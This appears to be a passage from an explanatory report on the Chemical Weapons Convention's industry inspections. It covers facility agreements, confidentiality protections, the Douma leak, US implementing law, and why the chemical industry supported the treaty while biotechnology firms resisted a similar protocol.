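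Practical training for the people who receive inspectors took longer to return. In 2026 the OPCW and Malaysia held a three-day course in Kuala Lumpur, the OPCW's first in-person training on industry inspections since 2022, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* (2026). The 33 participants, from 11 countries, included regulators and industry representatives. They acted as inspectors at a working plant, reviewing declarations and dealing with its staff. The organisers also tried grouping countries with similar chemical industries, so that officials could compare experiences with others who face the same kinds of inspection.

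### Facility agreements

For some sites, the OPCW and the government agree on the details of inspections in advance, in a facility agreement. At a Schedule 2 site like the ink maker's, the agreement fixes how often inspectors will come and how thorough they will be. It also sets out detailed procedures, which must follow the treaty's rules on the areas inspectors may visit, the records they may see, sampling and the length of the inspection.

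Every Schedule 1 facility must have an agreement, and so must every Schedule 2 site unless the government and the Secretariat agree that it is unnecessary. The inspectors draft the agreement on their first visit, and the two sides then have 90 days to conclude it. Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs have an agreement only if the government asks for one. At Schedule 1 facilities, the Secretariat may also leave a sealed container of photographs and plans for later teams to consult, according to the OPCW text of the Convention.

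The company may have a say in the agreement, although it is not a party to it. In the United States, it can help the government prepare for the negotiations, observe them as far as practicable and comment on the text. The agreement leaves less to argue about during a visit, which matters most at sites that inspectors return to. In Britain, inspectors visit Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average.

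### Who may refuse what

The company is the party least able to refuse an inspection. In India, refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence. A US company may withhold consent even if its site has a facility agreement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security will seek a warrant if the company has not consented within four hours of the notice.

Governments can refuse more, but mostly before an inspection begins. A state may reject any inspector on the OPCW's general list without giving a reason. Once it has been notified of an inspection, it can no longer have a member of that team removed. If its rejections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General must refer the matter to the Executive Council. At the airport, escorts may turn away equipment that does not match the approved list, but they may not restrict approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary.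 According to the British guide, a government can't refuse an inspection or sampling altogether.

During the visit, inspectors choose what to examine, within their mandate. The government can object to an interview question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the team submits the question in writing for the government to answer. In the United States, the leader of the escort team decides whether a request to see a building or record is reasonable. Inspectors cannot force their way in, but they can record a refusal in their report. If cooperation is poor, the Director-General must raise it with the government.

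The escorts' duties can therefore conflict. The Indian manual tells them to make sure the inspection goes smoothly and clear up inspectors' doubts, but also to protect the company's confidential information.

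## How trade secrets are protected

The ink maker has secrets that have nothing to do with weapons, such as its recipes, its reaction temperatures and the prices it charges each customer. A competitor could learn them from a dishonest inspector, or from a foreign official who reads the OPCW's files. The Convention's negotiators addressed both risks in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which requires the OPCW to ask for only the minimum information it needs. A longer policy (OPCW, 2017), which the OPCW has amended several times since 1997, sets out how staff should handle that information. Together, the two documents restrict what the OPCW collects at each stage, from the company's declaration to the files that other governments receive.

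### At the plant

Many trade secrets, including manufacturing processes, stay protected because companies do not have to declare them. During an inspection, the host government may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the visit, and the inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them. The government must still demonstrate compliance, and the policy forbids it to conceal a violation by calling the evidence confidential.

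Managed access puts this bargain into practice. Under the Verification Annex's rules for challenge inspections, hosts may, for example, remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, hosts may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

Suppose the pesticide maker has developed a faster process in one of its four plants. Its staff could cover the control-room screens that show temperatures and flow rates, and still let inspectors walk around the vessels and follow the pipes. Covering too much would be risky, because the OPCW might record an uncertainty.

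Inspectors may not record unrelated information they come across by accident, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The host government decides how secret a piece of information is, but it can't keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors, after consulting the hosts, still consider the fact relevant to compliance.

Much of the most sensitive material never leaves the plant. Inspectors can study flow diagrams, photographs and customer lists during the visit, and the company can then keep them locked up on site for the next team. Inspectors need the government's consent to take away anything that it regards as confidential and has not received a copy of.

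The policy also covers physical traces, since dust on a sleeve or in a filter could reveal what a plant makes. Inspectors may have to change their clothes, leave personal belongings outside an area or clean their equipment more thoroughly than usual. They can also send equipment to The Hague under a joint seal for decontamination or, as a last resort, leave it at the plant. None of these precautions may delay the inspection.

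### Testing a sample without revealing the recipe

A chemical analysis could reveal far more than a walk around the plant. Inspectors mainly use a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. The chromatograph carries the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different compounds emerge at different times. The spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments and records their masses, which form a pattern characteristic of that compound. An analyst who compared every pattern with a general chemical library could identify many of the ingredients in the ink.

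Restricted analysis limits what inspectors can learn from a sample. Their software, AMDIS, separates the patterns of compounds that emerge from the instrument together and compares them only with the OPCW's own database. It identifies a compound if the match is better than 80%, and displays only the compounds the inspectors are looking for, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2006 bulletin for US companies. If an ink sample has a dozen ingredients and the inspectors are searching for mustard gas, the result shows either mustard gas or nothing. The instrument can detect a few parts per million of a chemical, but in this use it does not measure how much is present.

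In the United States, escorts and inspectors agree in advance on which chemicals to search for. The bureau also generally proposes that the company first test a sample from the same point, with only the escorts watching. The company then knows roughly what the inspectors will find and can prepare an explanation.

The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a fact sheet from its laboratory, warns that the restriction may prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. According to the fact sheet, the database holds about 5,000 chemicals and might not include the scheduled chemical a plant is making. This is a real possibility because the Schedules cover whole families of compounds, some of them very large. A search for scheduled chemicals would also miss a new poison that is on no Schedule.

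The software still leaves the company at some risk. The instrument records the patterns of all the compounds before the software filters them, so someone with the original data file could analyse it again without the filter. This is why the British practice of checking that inspectors have erased their hard drives is important. The OPCW's policy also allows detachable parts that hold unrelated secrets to stay at the plant.

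### In The Hague and in other capitals

Once information reaches the Secretariat, staff protect it according to its classification. The OPCW uses three levels.

| Level | Harm if it leaked | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the Convention | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, plans for inspections |
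| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and test results, process diagrams, customer lists |

A government chooses which of the three levels applies to the information it supplies, including its declarations. If it reveals something sensitive during an inspection without naming a level, inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the government sets a time limit or agrees in writing to a change.

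OPCW staff of any rank need a work-related reason to read a file, and the Secretariat records who has seen each item and when. An employee normally needs a senior colleague's permission to copy a Highly Protected document, and every copy has a number. Where possible, staff also store files under codes that do not identify the plant.

The Secretariat must give a government at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about its territory. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment counts as this notice, and the government can then reject anyone it distrusts, such as a chemist who used to work for a competitor of one of its companies. All staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The Confidentiality Annex also forbids former staff to disclose what they learned in the job, with no time limit.

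Every member state is entitled to the declarations of all the others and to general reports on the results of verification, whatever their classification. A rival's government could therefore read how much thiodiglycol the ink maker used, but not the recipe, which the company never declared. The Secretariat must remove sensitive details from an inspection report, where necessary, before sharing it with anyone outside the Secretariat other than the inspected state.

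Governments that receive these files should protect them at least as well as comparable secrets of their own. If the OPCW asks, they must explain how they handle the files and name the people who received them. The policy relies on these answers and does not provide for inspections of government offices, so governments' handling of the files may be the weakest part of the system.

### When information leaks

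A company that suspects a leak needs its government's help, because only member states have the right to demand an investigation. The Director-General must investigate any breach that a member state alleges, and must also act without a complaint if there is enough indication that someone has broken the rules. During the investigation, the Director-General can suspend an employee or cut off their access to files.

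The penalties depend on who leaked the information and how much harm followed. Serving staff face ordinary disciplinary measures. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again or the loss of financial entitlements. For a serious breach that has caused damage, the Director-General may also waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. That helps only if some country has a suitable law and is willing to use it. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose valuable process is leaked can't claim compensation from it under the Convention.

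The Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between a member state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality. Two states can also bring it a dispute with each other. The Conference appoints its 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's regional groups, for two-year terms. The members first try to mediate. If that fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations. They can impose a binding settlement only between two states that have both agreed to it. Early on, the Commission asked for the Permanent Court of Arbitration to serve as its registry, because it feared that using the OPCW's own staff could look like a conflict of interest.

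The Confidentiality Commission had received no disputes by May 2016, 19 years after its creation (OPCW, 2016). Its members practice on invented cases, and the 2024 exercise covered conciliation and arbitration, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). The lack of disputes is consistent with good protection, but it could also mean that governments settle complaints quietly or that companies do not think a complaint is worth the trouble.

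### The Douma leak

The best-documented breach involved the investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, rather than a factory inspection. In May 2019 a website published an engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there, written by an OPCW inspector who had worked at the command post in Damascus. Critics used the assessment to dispute the OPCW's final report on the attack, released two months earlier.

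The inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). He had told them the OPCW was officially engaging them, although his team leader had instructed him not to contact outsiders. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second inspector kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation. The investigators interviewed 29 people and judged the breaches deliberate and serious, but did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the document to the website. Both men refused to cooperate. The OPCW responded with compulsory training and yearly declarations in which staff confirm they understand the rules.

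The case shows that classification and secrecy agreements can't stop a determined insider. It is harder to judge how often anything similar happens to industrial secrets. There appears to be no comparable published case involving a factory, but such a leak would not necessarily be made public. The OPCW shows its full investigation reports only to the people and governments directly involved, though any member state can ask for a version without the confidential details. The Director-General must also tell the Conference each year about breaches and lost documents. A company whose secrets had leaked might want to keep that from its customers and competitors. The public record therefore supports only the conclusion that industrial leaks have not become a well-known scandal.

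### Secrecy and public accountability

Secrecy also makes the OPCW's own work hard to check. The Director-General may publish general information about how the Convention is working, but needs a state's consent to release anything that refers specifically to it. The public can read how many inspections led to an issue requiring further attention, but people who live near a chemical plant can't find out from the OPCW whether an inspection there was one of them unless their government agrees.

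Staff can't easily fill the gap. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an account of the Douma dispute, describes how the OPCW's rules restricted what they could say to the media, in talks or in writing. The restriction is easy to defend for routine inspections, since companies would show inspectors much less if they expected to read about it in the press.

The defence is weaker when the OPCW investigates a chemical attack, because outsiders want to know how it reached its conclusions. Inspectors who believe a finding is wrong can object internally but can't publish the evidence. But the OPCW points out that the person who wrote the Douma assessment had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of the independent experts. Releasing that material could have answered the critics, but it might also have endangered witnesses.

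The inquiry's independence was also open to question, because the OPCW was investigating a leak that had damaged its own reputation, and its Deputy Director-General, Odette Melono, led the investigation. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*, told member states that two independent outsiders had assisted her. The classification rules raise a related concern, because they allow the OPCW to restrict information that would harm the "credibility of the Convention". Staff could read that as permission to hide mistakes, although the policy also requires the Director-General to weigh the benefits of openness.

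### Extra protection in the United States

Congress gave American companies more protection than the Convention does. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 1998), an owner may refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue a warrant if the government shows that the plant is subject to inspection, that the OPCW selected it properly and that the visit will stay within the treaty's limits. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. That could be difficult if the evidence came from a foreign intelligence service that did not want it revealed in court.

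The law bars inspectors from seeing financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data, along with most sales data, unless the Convention requires access. An FBI agent must accompany every visit, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, so a company does not have to worry that an official on the visit will fine it for an unrelated environmental or safety violation.

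Journalists and competitors can't use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain confidential business information the government collected under the Convention. The government may still share it with the OPCW, other member states, Congress and law enforcement agencies. It may also disclose information in the national interest, normally after giving the company 30 days' notice and a chance to object. An official who deliberately leaks protected information faces up to five years in prison. The same penalty applies to OPCW staff, though a prosecutor would presumably first need the Director-General to waive their immunity.

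American companies can also seek compensation, which the OPCW does not offer. A company that believes an inspector or official has revealed its secrets can sue the US government. If it presents enough initial evidence, the government must disprove the claim. The company must give a year's notice before suing, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the United States is held liable for an inspector's actions, the law calls for at least ten years of sanctions against that person and any foreign company that knowingly helped disclose the secret.

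The president may reject individual inspectors, and no court can review the decision. The law requires the president to give great weight to evidence of terrorism or serious crime, and to any risk to the country's security or "economic well-being". That last phrase is broad enough to cover suspected industrial espionage.

Two further provisions go beyond protecting trade secrets. Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory for analysis, and the president may refuse any facility inspection that might threaten national security.

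### The case against the American exceptions

The ban on exporting samples weakens an independent check, off-site analysis by OPCW-designated laboratories. The United States had two such laboratories in 2006, one run by the Army and one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Both had to pass the OPCW's regular proficiency tests, so there is no particular reason to doubt their competence. But other governments would have to trust American government laboratories to report a violation by an American plant. If a country with no designated laboratory copied the ban, nobody could analyze its samples off-site.

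The US president's power to refuse inspections is a more serious exception. The Convention protects military and commercial secrets through managed access, which still requires the host to let inspectors in. If every member state claimed the same power, a government with a hidden weapons programme could cite national security to keep inspectors out of the plant involved. The United States would also find it awkward to object, because its own law contains the same exception.

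Supporters of the exceptions can reply that the United States would not have joined the Convention without them. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, and many senators worried about industrial espionage and unconstitutional searches. The Senate approved the Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, only seven votes more than needed, and attached conditions including the sample ban and the warrant requirement. Losing a country with such a large chemical industry would probably have damaged verification far more than either condition did.

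This reply is weaker for the president's power to refuse inspections. Congress created that power in a law passed in October 1998, about 18 months after the United States joined the convention, so ratification can't have depended on that law. The power may have helped the law pass, and the government needed the law to bring private plants into the inspection system.

The sample ban has probably made little difference to routine inspections, because inspectors seldom take samples. It would matter more in a dispute over a suspicious result. The effect of the president's power to refuse inspections depends on whether presidents use it, and the law does little to reveal whether they do. The president must report to Congress each year on inspections that other countries have disrupted or delayed, but the law does not list the president's own refusals among the report's required contents.

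## Why the chemical industry accepted inspections

After the First World War, American chemical companies that had made poison gas successfully lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. In 1997, the industry's main trade association lobbied the Senate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would allow foreign inspectors into its members' plants.

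### From opponents to advisers

The industry's attitude began to change during the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their reputation, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1993). In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of US production capacity, began to support a global ban. OTA gives three reasons. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They preferred helping to write the treaty to having one imposed on them. And they expected good publicity for supporting a ban and very bad publicity for opposing it.

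Some companies also stopped cooperating with the US Army's chemical weapons programme. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the Army an ingredient for binary nerve-gas weapons. The government tried to force the sale but later backed down.

The CMA's board made support for the treaty formal policy in October 1987. It set up a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met US officials regularly. Companies elsewhere were less united, and the world's major producers disagreed about inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Diplomats in Geneva also could not agree how to separate weapons-related chemicals from those in ordinary industrial use, or how to design a workable system of checks (Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*).

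Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, called a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989 to break the impasse. About 400 delegates came, including representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Australia's prime minister put the number of governments at 65 in a statement published by PM Transcripts. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to work with governments for a global ban. The chief Australian industry delegate told the Los Angeles Times that the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement.

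The conference also produced an industry forum, which met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on how to inspect commercial plants. According to *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995), American diplomats defended the companies' positions on confidentiality, facility agreements and limits on intrusion, and all three became part of the treaty. Burck and Snyder had reason to stress the industry's influence because they were writing for a government that wanted companies' support, but the treaty does contain these protections.

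In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft covered plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors. This would spread the burden more evenly between countries and make it riskier to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. In return, the associations wanted procedures that protected their business interests.

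The negotiators widened the system considerably, but less than the industry had proposed. The US government first liked the industry's proposal, then realised that it would expose sensitive military sites to routine inspection. Some developing countries worried about the effect on their young chemical industries. The OCPF category, with its tentative language about "eventual" inspections, appears to have been the compromise.

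### What the trial inspections tested

Before the treaty was finished, governments rehearsed it. They held more than 200 national trial inspections at their own official and industrial sites. Australia submitted a paper on one in its chemical industry in June 1986, according to the catalogue of CBW Events. OTA describes three of the American trials:

| Date | Plant | Product | Type of inspection tested |
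|---|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | Akzo Chemicals, West Virginia | DMMP, a Schedule 2 chemical that can be turned into nerve agents | Routine |
| March 1990 | Alcolac, Baltimore | Thiodiglycol | Routine |
| September 1990 | Monsanto, Louisiana | A herbicide containing phosphorus | Challenge, with managed access |

The Baltimore trial covered every step for a Schedule 2 site, from the declaration and first visit to the drafting of a facility agreement and a routine inspection. Based on the results, OTA suggested that facility agreements might allow random sampling of undeclared vessels connected to declared reactors. Otherwise, a company could divert a chemical into a vessel that inspectors had no right to test. Agreements could also protect a secret catalyst by letting inspectors sample the raw materials and the finished product, but not the mixture in between.

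Other mock inspections showed how much a sample could reveal. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described them to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in its *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearings (1997). In one, chemists analysed soil and water from just outside buildings where a contractor made rocket propellant, and identified ingredients of classified formulas. At one industrial plant, they could still detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production ended. At another, they identified the product and some details of the process without taking a sample indoors.

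Bailey acknowledged that the negotiators had restricted sample analysis because of this danger. But she argued that a dishonest inspector could still take a sample by wiping a surface with a handkerchief or collecting air in a device disguised as a pen. A Commerce Department official replied that escorts would control what inspectors saw and how they used their instruments. Escorts can control the official instruments, but they would have trouble spotting a disguised sampling device.

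The trials helped negotiators refine the procedures and gave companies some practice, though specific treaty clauses are hard to trace to specific trials. Supporters also exaggerated the trials. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997), in *Industry, business support CWC*, claimed that the CMA had tested the treaty in seven "full-fledged" trial inspections at chemical facilities. By OTA's count, the United States had held seven trials of all kinds by 1993. Two were simulations, and only four took place at commercial chemical plants.

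### Reputation and influence

Concern for its reputation is a plausible explanation for the industry's change of mind. Toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, forced families from their homes in the late 1970s. In 1984, seven manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange agreed to pay about $180 million to settle claims over it, and that December a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies would not have wanted the public to associate them with nerve gas as well.

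But the CMA began supporting a ban in 1978, before both the settlement and Bhopal, so those events can only have strengthened its support. Reputation also explains support for a ban better than support for inspections. The companies could have condemned chemical weapons in public while quietly lobbying for the weakest possible checks, but in 1991 they asked for checks on more plants.

The desire to shape the rules explains that request better. If governments were going to inspect chemical plants anyway, Western companies had reason to want their competitors elsewhere inspected too. They also had reason to prefer routine inspections to challenge inspections. News of an accusation could harm a company even if inspectors found nothing, and industry representatives expected governments to rarely accuse plants that inspectors already visited routinely.

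The companies were willing to lose some confidential information in return for this influence. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the CMA's work on the treaty, said in January 1989 that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, read this aloud at the 1997 hearing. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, answered that the negotiators had since added the protections companies needed. The date of Carpenter's remark suggests that the industry had already decided to accept inspections and was bargaining over the terms.

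Large chemical companies were also used to regulators. One manufacturer with about 50,000 employees had 1,700 people who spent most of their time complying with federal and state regulations. For a company like that, the Convention added only a few more forms and an occasional inspection.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The Convention penalises countries that stay out by restricting their trade in scheduled chemicals.

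| Category | Exports to countries outside the Convention |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Allowed for the first three years with a certificate of peaceful use, then banned |
| Schedule 3 | Allowed with a certificate of peaceful use; members could consider stricter controls after five years |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | No restriction |

The negotiators meant these rules to pressure governments that might want chemical weapons, since a country that refused to join could lose its supply of important precursors. But the same rules would have applied to the United States if the Senate had not approved the treaty by 29 April 1997, when it was due to enter into force.

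The CMA used this threat in its lobbying, but its figures changed. In the autumn of 1996 it said American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports. By March 1997 it had lowered its upper estimate to $227 million. When Helms asked about the difference in April, Webber said $500 million to $600 million was the correct figure for exports and imports combined.

Some of the treaty's supporters blurred this distinction. An undated White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, referred to $600 million a year in "sales". The fact sheet that the same working group issued on the day of the hearing correctly called it two-way trade.

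The corrected export figure was only 0.38% of US chemical exports, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (RPC) in *Important Questions Remain* (1997). Helms argued that even this was too high, because more than half of it came from one pesticide, Amiton, which American companies sold mainly to countries that had not ratified the treaty. The Convention would not have required those countries to stop buying it. Webber could not answer on the spot and promised an analysis, which had not arrived when the committee printed the record. If Helms was right, the exports at risk were worth less than $114 million a year, or under 0.2% of the total, at least until the buyers joined the treaty.

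The RPC also estimated that up to $426 million a year in imports was at risk, but thought that American producers would eventually benefit by making those chemicals at home. Even if they did, buyers would first have had to find new suppliers and perhaps pay more.

Webber worried more that foreign governments would restrict trade beyond what the treaty required. Germany had announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April, and Webber feared that similar barriers could affect a good part of the industry's $61 billion in annual exports. Helms doubted that European governments would block trade with European-owned plants, which made up a little under 30% of the CMA's membership. Neither side estimated how large these indirect losses might be.

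Trade therefore helps explain why the CMA lobbied so hard in 1996 and 1997, when the penalties were close, but it cannot explain why the association first supported a ban almost two decades earlier. Some companies may also have hoped for new sales. Carpenter had told senators that an effective treaty might lead to looser export controls, and OTA thought this prospect gave the industry a strong incentive to support the treaty. Critics took the prospect of looser controls as evidence that companies wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to hostile states, an accusation that Webber called shameful.

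### What companies expected to pay

Estimates of the cost of an inspection varied enormously, partly because they covered different kinds of site.

| Source of estimate | What it covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company in the first US trial | Its staff's time, about 100 hours | $10,000 |
| Dixie Chemical | One inspection | Up to about $50,000 |
| Sterling Chemicals | Preparing for and hosting one inspection | At least $200,000 to $300,000 |
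| US Department of Defense | A large, complex site with secret or highly proprietary work | $200,000 to $500,000 |
| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock | Yearly reporting for three oil refineries | Up to $500,000 |

The lowest figure was probably too low for a real inspection, because the trial did not follow the procedures a company would need for foreign inspectors. OTA thought the Defense Department's figures were probably too high, because they included one-time purchases, such as equipment covers, and seemed to overestimate the staff needed. Companies would also become more efficient with practice.

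Ultramar's estimate appears to rest on a misunderstanding. The company expected to report chemicals such as chlorine, sulfur, hydrogen and ammonia, none of which is on a Schedule or counts as an organic chemical. The Commerce Department also listed refineries that process sulfur-containing crude oil as exempt.

The administration expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial plants a year. Even at the high estimate of $300,000 each, they would have cost companies a total of $12 million a year. By the CMA's figures, the industry had spent about 400 times as much on environmental compliance in 1992.

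The paperwork was lighter than opponents suggested. The administration expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations, and more than 90% of those would only have to fill in a three-page form, much of it names, addresses and boxes to tick. For the other companies, the Commerce Department estimated that the paperwork would take 2.5 to 9 hours per chemical, according to the RPC. In 1993, OTA had reported a preliminary estimate that at least 10,000 American plants were above the OCPF threshold. The estimates probably fell partly because governments had since agreed to exempt makers of polymers and of chemicals produced by biological processes.

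### The case against the treaty in 1997

Opponents had a stronger argument about small companies. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had also run a large drug company, told the committee that big companies get along well with big government and can use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Helms pointed out that the CMA represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect thousands.

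Many of those companies knew little about the treaty. When the government invited 2,400 firms to seminars on it in early 1993, only 110 took part. But not all small companies opposed the treaty. A third of the CMA's members had annual sales below $100 million, and a second trade association that consisted mostly of small chemical firms also supported ratification. The main lobby group for small businesses expected its members to be unaffected.

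Dixie Chemical, a small Houston manufacturer, made the most specific objection, which was that inspections could reveal its production methods. Its vice president, Ralph Johnson, explained that producers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene compete mainly on scale and the cost of raw materials, and can buy their technology from engineering companies. Specialty producers like Dixie make small batches and compete mainly on methods they have developed themselves. An inspector who watched one of Dixie's reactors might learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. Johnson did not find the paperwork especially burdensome.

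The Commerce Department's witness replied that a facility agreement could keep inspectors away from Dixie's secrets, and that the company would face no inspections for at least the first three years. The objection became more relevant later, because the OPCW's scoring formula gives more weight to some kinds of specialty producer.

Executives at the same company sometimes disagreed about the treaty. Sterling's chief executive wrote to the committee that it was unacceptable to give foreign inspectors almost unlimited access to the company's processes. The same week, another Sterling executive signed the CMA board's letter urging the Senate to approve the treaty.

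Opponents also argued that the treaty would do little for security, because countries such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea might never join and countries that did join might cheat. Steve Forbes, a magazine publisher and former presidential candidate, warned that the treaty would give Americans a false sense of safety and weaken their defences against chemical attack. Webber replied that the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons and controlling exports of their ingredients, and that the treaty would make other countries do the same. The industry's support weakened the claim that the treaty would ruin American business, though it did not settle the dispute over security. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, nine days after the hearing and five days before the treaty entered into force.

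### The industry's role since 1997

The industry has kept an organised role in the system since then. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), whose members represented about 80% of world chemical production, told the member states that the treaty had so far balanced verification with legitimate business interests. Its paper, *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also reported no major problems with how the Technical Secretariat protected confidential information. This is useful evidence because the ICCA would have had reason to complain about such problems.

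The ICCA's support had limits. It regarded routine inspections as a way to build confidence, and thought governments should use challenge inspections to pursue suspected violations. It therefore opposed making routine inspections more intensive, and did not see sampling as a high priority. It wanted inspectors to learn more about modern control rooms, where a computer may hold the only record of what a plant has made. It also complained that more than half of the member states had not yet passed the necessary laws, which left some plants undeclared and gave their owners an unfair advantage.

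These are reasonable requests from companies that host inspections, but meeting all of them would make cheating harder to detect. If routine inspectors are not allowed to look harder when they are suspicious, detection depends heavily on governments' willingness to request a challenge inspection.

By 2015 the ICCA and the OPCW were working together through a joint steering committee and its Chemical Industry Coordination Group. According to the ICCA, its representatives also advise several OPCW bodies and helped draft The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for chemists. These arrangements give companies a regular way to raise practical complaints before they become disputes between governments. They also give the industry privileged access to the organisation that inspects it.

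### Why drug and biotechnology companies resisted a similar system

The American drug and biotechnology associations supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but over the next few years they resisted a plan for visits under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance, as Rosenberg notes in *Allergic Reaction*. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one.

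The draft protocol included random "transparency visits" to declared sites and short-notice investigations of suspected violations, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*. Negotiators also discussed visits to clear up questions about declarations. American drug companies thought visits made without an accusation would put their trade secrets and reputations at risk. The chemical industry, by contrast, had seen routine visits as protection against accusations.

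This is partly because the two treaties would have affected drug and biotechnology companies very differently. The chemical treaty exempted many products made by biological processes, so supporting it placed little burden on most biotechnology firms. The biological protocol would have made them a main target of inspections.

Biotechnology companies also doubted that the visits would work. An industry source told Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, that a company could not guarantee the exact number of fermenters at a site on any given day, so a wrong count should not be grounds for a visit. Industry officials added that a cheat who had advance notice could clean the equipment with bleach. Chemical inspectors face a similar problem, but they can at least check a plant's mass balance. A small culture of microbes can grow into a large one, so inspectors can learn less about what a biotechnology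 plant made from records of what it bought.

A bad experience may have hardened the companies' attitude. Bailey told senators that Russian officials who visited an American drug company under an exchange agreement later told reporters, without evidence, that it was making biological weapons. Bailey was probably referring to the badly handled visit to a Pfizer plant that the State Department arranged in 1994.

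The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said that the draft would not improve verification and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk", as International Information Programs reports in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). Dando and Whitby (2025) also quote him as saying that the traditional approach to arms control was unworkable for biological weapons.

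The companies clearly had some influence. Their demands for managed access and fewer visits helped to weaken the draft, and its weakness then became an argument for rejecting it. But the government also had its own reasons, as its review found 37 serious problems, including a risk to secret research on defences against biological weapons. The Pentagon also opposed the protocol and wanted limits on inspections, according to Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol*. Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. He had reason to deny it even if it was true, but the Pentagon's opposition makes his denial more believable.

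Government policy also helps explain why the companies were hostile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the protocol, the Clinton administration made little effort to recruit leaders of the biological industries as partners. Chemical executives, by contrast, had spent years advising negotiators and rehearsing inspections before anyone asked them to accept a finished treaty. The government never seriously tested whether similar involvement would win over drug companies, which might still have objected because their secrets are valuable and biological cheating is harder to detect.

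Industry was probably responsible for much of the weakness of the proposed visits, and government policy for most of the decision to reject the protocol. Whether the protocol would have succeeded with American support is less certain. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had just accepted the chairman's draft as a basis for the final decisions. But Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have deadlocked anyway, because some of those states had wanted to weaken the Biological Weapons Convention all along.

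## Whether inspections continued through political crises

Since 2013, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have accused one another of chemical attacks, argued over who should investigate them and declined to re-elect Russia to the OPCW's Executive Council. Inspectors kept visiting chemical plants throughout. The sharpest falls in industry inspections came instead from a cash shortage in 2001 and 2002 and from the pandemic from 2020. In late 2026 a second cash shortage threatened to stop the inspections again.

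### The yearly record

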